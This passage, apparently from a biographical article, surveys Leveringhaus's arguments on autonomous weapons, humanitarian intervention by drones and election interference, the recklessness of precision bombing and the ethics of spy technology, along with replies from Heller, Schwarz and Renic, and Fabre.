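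Cantrell also takes Leveringhaus to be defending a right to a dignified death, and replies that burning or drowning in war is not dignified. Leveringhaus makes much the same point in the 2022 chapter and states that the argument does not depend on dignity.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that nearly all such criticism of autonomous weapons assumes a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear. Psychological research shows that people are not like this, least of all in combat, and Heller expects machines to comply with the laws of war better than people do. In a reply to critics, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) names Leveringhaus among those who would reject the weapons even if they caused fewer civilian casualties.

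The 2022 chapter accepts that a large enough reduction in casualties could justify the weapons, so it does not hold that position. The 2016 article may not have held it either. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, the article already applied "threshold deontology", the view that moral constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake.

Heller has a better objection to the appeal to compassion, an argument he attributes to Leveringhaus and others. He argues that sparing a lawful target can have unintended consequences that make war less humane, and that compassion in soldiers comes with bias, anger and fear. An army that keeps human soldiers because they might show mercy also keeps the risk that they might commit a massacre. Leveringhaus can reply that the ability to refuse still has value, but that value has to be weighed against the harm human soldiers may do.

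Schwarz and Renic, responding to Heller, deny that critics think soldiers are good. They hold that killing has a moral meaning only humans can understand, so people must make the judgement and take responsibility for it. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. Their position is stricter than Leveringhaus's because it treats killing with autonomous weapons as intrinsically wrong.

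Shany and Shereshevsky build on Leveringhaus more directly. They point out that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. Autonomous weapons could make it standard practice to use all the force the law allows against every legitimate target. They also consider the person under attack, who can hope to be spared only if someone is still free to hold back. Like Leveringhaus, they think a dramatic reduction in suffering could override these concerns. They admit that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their case, though its restraint would still be programmed.

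### Practical dangers and recent weapons

In the last part of the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus drops the assumption of a perfect weapon. They argue that a machine could reliably tell people from objects but could not tell combatants from non-combatants, and they find it hard to see how it ever could. Armed forces might therefore have little interest in autonomous weapons that hunt people, and be more likely to build submarines that hunt submarines, aircraft that destroy radar stations and robots that attack tanks.

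Leveringhaus still doubts that anyone can show that a particular technology causes more wars, but thinks autonomous weapons could encourage secrecy because they would suit small covert attacks. A stealth aircraft that needs no contact with an operator could enter another country unnoticed, destroy a research facility and leave the public with little chance to question the government responsible.

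It may also be impossible to switch the weapons off. Landmines keep killing after a war ends, and an autonomous submarine on the high seas could remain far more ready to fight than an old mine. In 2014 Leveringhaus and Giacca suggested that such weapons might be lawful on the high seas. The absence of civilians there makes accidents less likely, but it does not help anyone regain control of the weapons.

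Leveringhaus's main practical objection to autonomous weapons is that deploying them is reckless, with few exceptions, such as in extremely remote places. They are more flexible than automated weapons and therefore less predictable, so their users accept a risk of accidents they cannot specify. A robot tank might run over a civilian on its way to a target. A submarine might mistake a refugee boat for an enemy vessel, or a robot might learn to treat all children as threats after one child throws a stone at it.

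Leveringhaus expects the reply that humans are unpredictable too. They answer that human error would remain because the machines could not replace soldiers in every task, and that the machines were unlikely to perform better than people at that stage of development. Leveringhaus adds that an armed system can do more damage than any single soldier. This last comparison is unfair, because a robot tank should be compared with a crewed tank.

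Recent wars support some of these claims better than others. Schwarz (2025) reports in *On the new demise of ethics* that accounts of AI-enabled autonomous weapons in the field are increasing during the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 looked for objects, as Leveringhaus expected machines would, and nobody could recall them, which fits the worry about control. Unpredictability explains only part of what happened, however. Perhaps nobody foresaw the fatal error, but anyone could have foreseen that people would be near a petrol station, so recklessness is the stronger charge.

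The suggestion that armed forces would not want machines to pursue people has held up less well. Heller cites a 2024 newspaper report about a Ukrainian drone that locked onto a man and then followed him by camera without a pilot. The drone's ability to track him does not show that it could determine whether he was a combatant.

Heller thinks machines could often learn to make that distinction, because the law relies largely on visible signs such as uniforms, raised hands and white flags. He expects them to do well sooner in the air and at sea than in crowded cities, where success may take decades or never come. Schwarz and Renic reply that bad weather, camouflage and poor training data can all make computer vision fail. They also found that Heller's figure of nearly 95 per cent certainty in recognising weapons came from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls.

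This evidence does not show that a weapon can reliably tell fighters from civilians in a town, or that the task is impossible. Leveringhaus's premise is plausible for militias, wounded soldiers and civilians who have stopped fighting, but much less so for uniformed troops on open ground. The broad charge of unpredictability is also more plausible in some cases than in others. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, a 2024 article, argues that reliability depends on who uses a system and where, and so cannot support a conclusion about all such weapons.

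Leveringhaus does not call for a ban in his later work. In the 2016 book he again asks how anyone can ban a weapon without knowing what it is. He comes closest to the campaigners' position in the 2017 post, where he objects morally to developing the weapons as well as using them. But in the 2022 chapter he argues that moral repugnance would not by itself justify a legal prohibition, and he leaves the legal question aside. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, as of late 2025 the UN expert group on these weapons seemed unlikely to agree on a new treaty, although some states were still pressing for a binding one.

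## Work at Surrey on intervention, bombing and espionage

### The centre and the Leverhulme project

At Surrey, Leveringhaus returned to the subject of their thesis, military humanitarian intervention, and asked how new technology had changed it. The university already had a centre for such work, the Centre for International Intervention, which Aaronson had founded. The centre brings researchers together with people from government, business and charities. Its four research themes are humanitarianism, law, ethics and geopolitics, according to the University of Surrey's *Centre for International Intervention*.

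Leveringhaus has run the centre with Nick Kitchen, an international relations scholar who also taught the module on intervention with them. Kitchen now directs the Centre for the Study of Global Power Competition. The intervention centre's staff page on the University of Surrey website lists only Leveringhaus under "Director", though it still gives their title as Co-Director, and it lists Aaronson as Director Emeritus. The centre shows few signs of recent activity. Its research page has no upcoming events and features only one report, on drones, which followed the 2012 workshop.

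Leveringhaus brought to Surrey a research project they had started with Pattison at Manchester. The Leverhulme Trust gave it £120,000, and it ran from August 2016 to September 2019, according to the University of Surrey's *The politics of rescue revisited*. The title seems to refer to Walzer's essay "The Politics of Rescue". Theorists of intervention had usually imagined a state massacring its own people and an outside army sent to stop it. By 2016 the Islamic State group was committing atrocities without being a recognised state, and western governments were fighting it largely from the air. Leveringhaus asked what such armed groups, and weapons like drones, meant for the ethics of intervention.

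The project included a workshop at Manchester in December 2017 on a book in which the philosophers Fernando Tesón and Bas van der Vossen debate whether humanitarian intervention is justified. In September 2019 a two-day conference marked twenty years since the war in Kosovo, with the military historian Lawrence Freedman as its main speaker. The only publication on the project's page came out in April 2021, after the grant had ended. Part of that publication developed from a smaller Surrey project called "Bots of Hate" and a talk at a workshop on artificial intelligence. Leveringhaus also worked on AI through the university's interest group on ethics and AI.

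### Intervention without an army

In *Beyond Military Humanitarian Intervention* (2021), an article in *The Philosophical Journal of Conflict and Violence*, Leveringhaus asks whether technology could let outsiders protect people in another state without a large military operation, and whether this would be desirable. The article begins with Kosovo, where NATO's members were reluctant to risk their soldiers' lives. They might not have intervened if they had been unable to bomb from a safe height, and they could hardly have called the war humanitarian without claiming that their weapons were precise. Leveringhaus concludes that moral arguments about intervention often contain hidden assumptions about the weapons available.

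Whether less harmful weapons give states reason to intervene more often depends on what intervention is for. Walzer allows it only in response to crimes that "shock the conscience of mankind", such as genocide or enslavement, because he thinks states protect the political communities within them. Leveringhaus calls this minimalist interventionism. Maximalists, among them Fabre and Tesón, would use intervention to protect a much wider range of human rights. Tesón imagines a green button that would end every human rights violation in a country without causing any harm. He thinks outsiders may press it, so his only objection to intervening more often is the harm done by war. If technology reduces that harm, a maximalist has reason to intervene in more cases. A minimalist also welcomes the reduction, but does not see it as a reason to allow intervention against more kinds of crime.

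The philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman made one such proposal in 2008. They worried that wars of intervention often do disproportionate harm, and suggested that outsiders might instead assassinate the leaders responsible for the worst abuses. Leveringhaus adds that tyrants are hard to reach. In 1939 the carpenter Georg Elser hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall where Hitler was to speak. It went off after Hitler had left, killing eight people and injuring sixty-two.

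A drone might have done better, because its pilot could wait until few bystanders were near or call off the attack. Leveringhaus notes that a future drone might need no pilot once programmed, which could make it faster and harder to detect. But then no one could call off the attack, and the argument from human agency is meant to protect that ability.

Leveringhaus rejects two common objections to this use of drones. The first is that the target cannot fight back. This is true of every assassination and was largely true of the bombing in Kosovo, and Leveringhaus thinks the imbalance is tolerable if it stops atrocities. The second is that states would abuse a permission to assassinate. States can also abuse the right of self-defence by inventing a threat, yet few people would ban defensive wars, so critics would have to show that assassination is more open to abuse.

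Leveringhaus takes the problem of accountability more seriously. Germany's parliament argued fiercely over Kosovo, and in August 2013 British MPs voted against military action in Syria. When Britain used drones two years later to kill two of its own citizens there, the government told the public only afterwards. Altman and Wellman suggest an international body that would oversee assassinations and let leaders answer the charges against them, but Leveringhaus replies that a leader with this much warning would hide.

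Leveringhaus also doubts that killing a leader would achieve enough. It is hard to see how an assassination would have ended the Rwandan genocide, in which neighbours killed one another. A group like Islamic State can continue without its leader, and a dead tyrant may leave a power vacuum in which others commit the same abuses. Drones would also have to attack the perpetrators to protect people effectively, and the operation would then begin to look like an ordinary air campaign. These examples show that assassination would often fail, but Altman and Wellman could still defend it against regimes that depend heavily on one person.

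In the other proposal, from 2018, Fabre defends foreign interference in elections. She argues that voters have no right to authorise human rights violations, so they lose their claim against outside interference if they are about to elect an extremist who would commit such violations. Leveringhaus does not dispute this argument but asks what outsiders could usefully do.

Foreign governments could delete names from the electoral register or tamper with voting machines, but if anyone found out, the state could annul the election or the extremist could seize power. They could try to persuade voters openly, as Barack Obama did when he urged Britain to stay in the European Union in 2016. But opponents can easily turn such an appeal against the side it was meant to help, so foreign governments that interfere usually disguise themselves or lie. For example, they might spread a false forecast of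 rain to keep some voters at home, and a rival power could then flood social media with forecasts of sunshine. In an already divided country, this contest could destroy what trust remains and lead to the violence that the interference was meant to prevent. A democracy that interferes in secret also avoids scrutiny by its own citizens.

Outsiders may misjudge the candidates too. In 1994 someone could have argued that radicals in the African National Congress would violate the rights of white South Africans once Nelson Mandela was in power. Leveringhaus calls it ludicrous to suggest that a foreign state should therefore have stopped Mandela from winning. The example is good because the fear had some basis at the time, and an intervener would have had to act before knowing whether it was justified.

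In reply to Fabre, Leveringhaus also separates two arguments for deceiving voters. The backward-looking argument is that the voters have forfeited rights and so cannot complain of interference as such, but this does little to establish which methods are permissible. The forward-looking argument is that it is better to deceive people during an election than to bomb their country later. Leveringhaus finds this second argument "not unattractive", though it works only if the deception prevents a war and does not help to cause one. Election hackers and assassins also have no rules comparable to those that just war theory gives soldiers.

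The thesis had also relied on forfeiture, the idea that a state guilty of atrocities loses its claim to be left alone. Leveringhaus does not withdraw that view in 2021, and still defines a justified military humanitarian intervention as one that violates no right of the target state. Leveringhaus also thinks neither new method could fully replace military intervention. The main change is that the thesis was about whether outsiders have a right to intervene, while the article is about which methods would work and who could hold the interveners to account. Leveringhaus's doubts about assassination fit the thesis, which had required interveners to help rebuild political institutions, because a missile cannot do that.

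Leveringhaus finds more promise in technology that helps people protect themselves. A state with digital expertise could help an unstable democracy defend its voting systems against foreign hackers. States could also give drones to a government that has lost territory to an armed group, use drones to record abuses in remote areas, or give local activists the means to answer authoritarian propaganda. Most of this is traditional foreign policy, and Leveringhaus describes the gift of drones as "plain old foreign military assistance". A familiar risk is that the government might use the drones against its own people.

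### Precise weapons and civilian deaths

Leveringhaus looked more closely at the promise of precision in a response to Bruce Cronin's book *Bugsplat* (2018). The title is the informal name of a program the American military uses to model collateral damage, the harm that attacks on military targets do to civilians. Cronin studies wars fought by the United States, other NATO members and Israel. Collateral damage in these wars is high, even though these states largely comply with international humanitarian law and have sophisticated precision weapons.

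Cronin traces the damage to the tactics, strategies and weapons these states choose. Citing Cronin, Leveringhaus (2023) explains in *Technology in Espionage and Counterintelligence* that overconfidence is part of the problem. Commanders believe precise weapons will keep casualties low, so they use them in places where using force at all may be reckless. A bomb that hits the right building in a crowded street can still kill the people next door.

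In the summary on their University of Surrey profile, Leveringhaus accepts Cronin's explanation but says that Cronin largely avoids the ethical questions it raises. They call the book's central idea "legal recklessness" and argue that it depends on an unstated moral judgement. The phrase fits a state that obeys the law but takes unjustified risks with civilians' lives.

Suppose an air force plans two hundred attacks on a city and expects each to kill two civilians. A military lawyer might find every attack proportionate, because the law judges each attack separately. But the planners know the whole campaign will probably kill about four hundred civilians. Someone who calls the campaign reckless goes beyond the legal test and judges that the planners should have fought differently, or not at all.

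Leveringhaus then asks what legal recklessness means for the distinction between legitimate acts of war and terrorism. People often base this distinction on intention, since a terrorist means to kill civilians while a bomber crew only foresees their deaths. That difference remains in a reckless campaign, but it is a weaker excuse if the planners could predict hundreds of deaths and had a safer way to fight. In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus would call the use of autonomous weapons reckless because their behaviour is hard to predict. Cronin's cases are troubling instead because the weapons largely work as their users expect.

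Leveringhaus discusses both subjects in "Autonomous Weapons and the Future of Armed Conflict", a chapter in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Oxford University Press, 2021). He compares two accounts of recent wars, the "Humane Warfare Narrative", in which better weapons make war less destructive, and the "Excessive Risk Narrative", in which armed forces expose non-combatants to too much danger. Martin Shaw, a sociologist of war, had called western campaigns "risk-transfer war" because they protect soldiers by shifting risk to civilians. For instance, a pilot who flies high to avoid enemy fire may be less able to see who is on the ground.

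Leveringhaus expects autonomous weapons to continue this transfer of risk and thinks it unlikely that they will make war humane. Leveringhaus also denies that they are on a par with precision weapons. This distinction makes sense, because a person chooses the target of a guided missile. The chapter gives more weight to the differences between the two kinds of weapon than the 2016 book did, which put them on a continuum.

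The chapter ends by applying the argument to military intervention, where transferring risk to civilians is especially hard to defend because they may be the people the interveners came to save. The prediction may not hold in every case. If an army replaced heavy artillery with autonomous drones, civilians might be safer, even though the drones were less predictable than a guided missile.

In another chapter, Leveringhaus examines how autonomous weapons might affect relations between states. Leveringhaus thinks lawyers, ethicists and technologists have dominated the debate, and turns to three schools of international relations theory. Realists emphasise power and rivalry, liberals institutions and shared interests, and constructivists norms and identities. Leveringhaus uses all three to ask whether the weapons would make states less able or less willing to cooperate when no higher authority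 can compel them to. The chapter concludes that the theories offer useful insights but may need to be revised as states begin to use the weapons.

### Spy technology

In the essay on espionage, Leveringhaus applies the lesson of precision weapons to *Spying through a Glass Darkly* (2022), a book by their former supervisor, Fabre. They wrote this critique for a discussion of the book that Espindola organised for the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. In *Probing the Limits of Ethical Espionage*, Espindola calls the book the most systematic and rigorous ethical treatment of international espionage so far.

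Fabre imagines a state in conflict with a paramilitary group. The state can send an agent to befriend the group's fighters or hide insect-sized robots in their homes. If both methods would produce the same information, Fabre prefers the robots, because the state has a duty not to put its agent in unnecessary danger. The fighters have less control over what a hidden robot hears than over what they tell a new friend, but Fabre does not think this matters morally, because their activities have made them liable to surveillance. She finds no deep moral difference between human spies and spy technology, though she treats cyber intelligence as a possible exception.

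Leveringhaus first strengthens this argument. The fighters still have some control, since they can encrypt their messages or search their homes for bugs. A human agent might also have to prove their loyalty by torturing or killing someone. The robots therefore protect other people as well as the agent, and Leveringhaus considers this the better reason to use them.

Fabre's comparison replaces an agent with a robot and keeps everything else the same. Leveringhaus objects that in practice a new technology rarely serves as a like-for-like replacement, because it leads people to do things they would not have done before. Suppose guided missiles reduce the civilian deaths in each attack from four to two, and an air force therefore carries out thirty attacks instead of ten. Total civilian deaths rise from forty to sixty, even though each attack kills fewer civilians.

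Leveringhaus fears that easy surveillance could have a similar effect. The East German secret police had to spend months or years getting their agent Günter Guillaume close to the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, with no guarantee of success. American intelligence tapped Angela Merkel's phone from a listening station on the roof of the embassy in Berlin, and Leveringhaus guesses that a skilled technician needed only hours or days to decrypt the signal. If spying is this easy, agencies may do it without a good reason. Leveringhaus admits that two famous cases cannot show how often states spy on one another's leaders, because successful operations usually stay secret.

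Spying might also replace cooperation. Leveringhaus speculates that governments spied on one another's plans to buy COVID-19 vaccines when they could have bid together. Leveringhaus gives no evidence for this in the essay and concedes that joint bids could have delayed vaccination.

The danger to innocent people is easier to establish. A robot in a fighter's home will record the fighter's family too. To train an AI program to judge whether fighters are lying or speaking in code, developers need recordings, possibly including conversations between civilians. Leveringhaus compares this with the transfer of risk in war, although losing privacy is much less serious than losing one's life.

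Spy technology can also make it hard to tell intelligence work from war. A drone can watch a suspect for weeks and then kill them, and Leveringhaus worries that insect-sized robots could do the same, and that the killing would be hard to trace to a state. It is unclear whether such an operation counts as espionage, an act of war or both, and therefore which rules apply. Private companies make the problem harder when they develop technology that civilians, spies and soldiers can all use.

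Leveringhaus ends by asking whether states should sometimes refrain from developing a spy technology if its long-term effects would be extremely harmful. John Forge, two of whose books Leveringhaus has reviewed, raises a broader question and argues that nobody may design weapons at all.

In *Reply to Critics*, Fabre (2023) accepts that spy technology can have the effects Leveringhaus describes, but points out that older inventions caused similar alarm. After German submarines did great damage in the First World War, some people in Britain wanted to ban submarine warfare. She adds that if people must judge each technology case by case, as she and Leveringhaus both believe, ethicists may have little to say about technology in general.

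Fabre's main reply is that nobody knows the long-term effects of a technology while it is still being developed. If a state held back out of caution, its enemies would probably go ahead, and she thinks it would be wrong for leaders to take that risk with their citizens' safety. She therefore looks to international agreements like those that already prohibit certain weapons. In 2014, Leveringhaus and Giacca had doubted that states would give up robotic weapons in which they had invested heavily. An agreement on spy technology would be even harder to enforce, because states try to hide their use of it.
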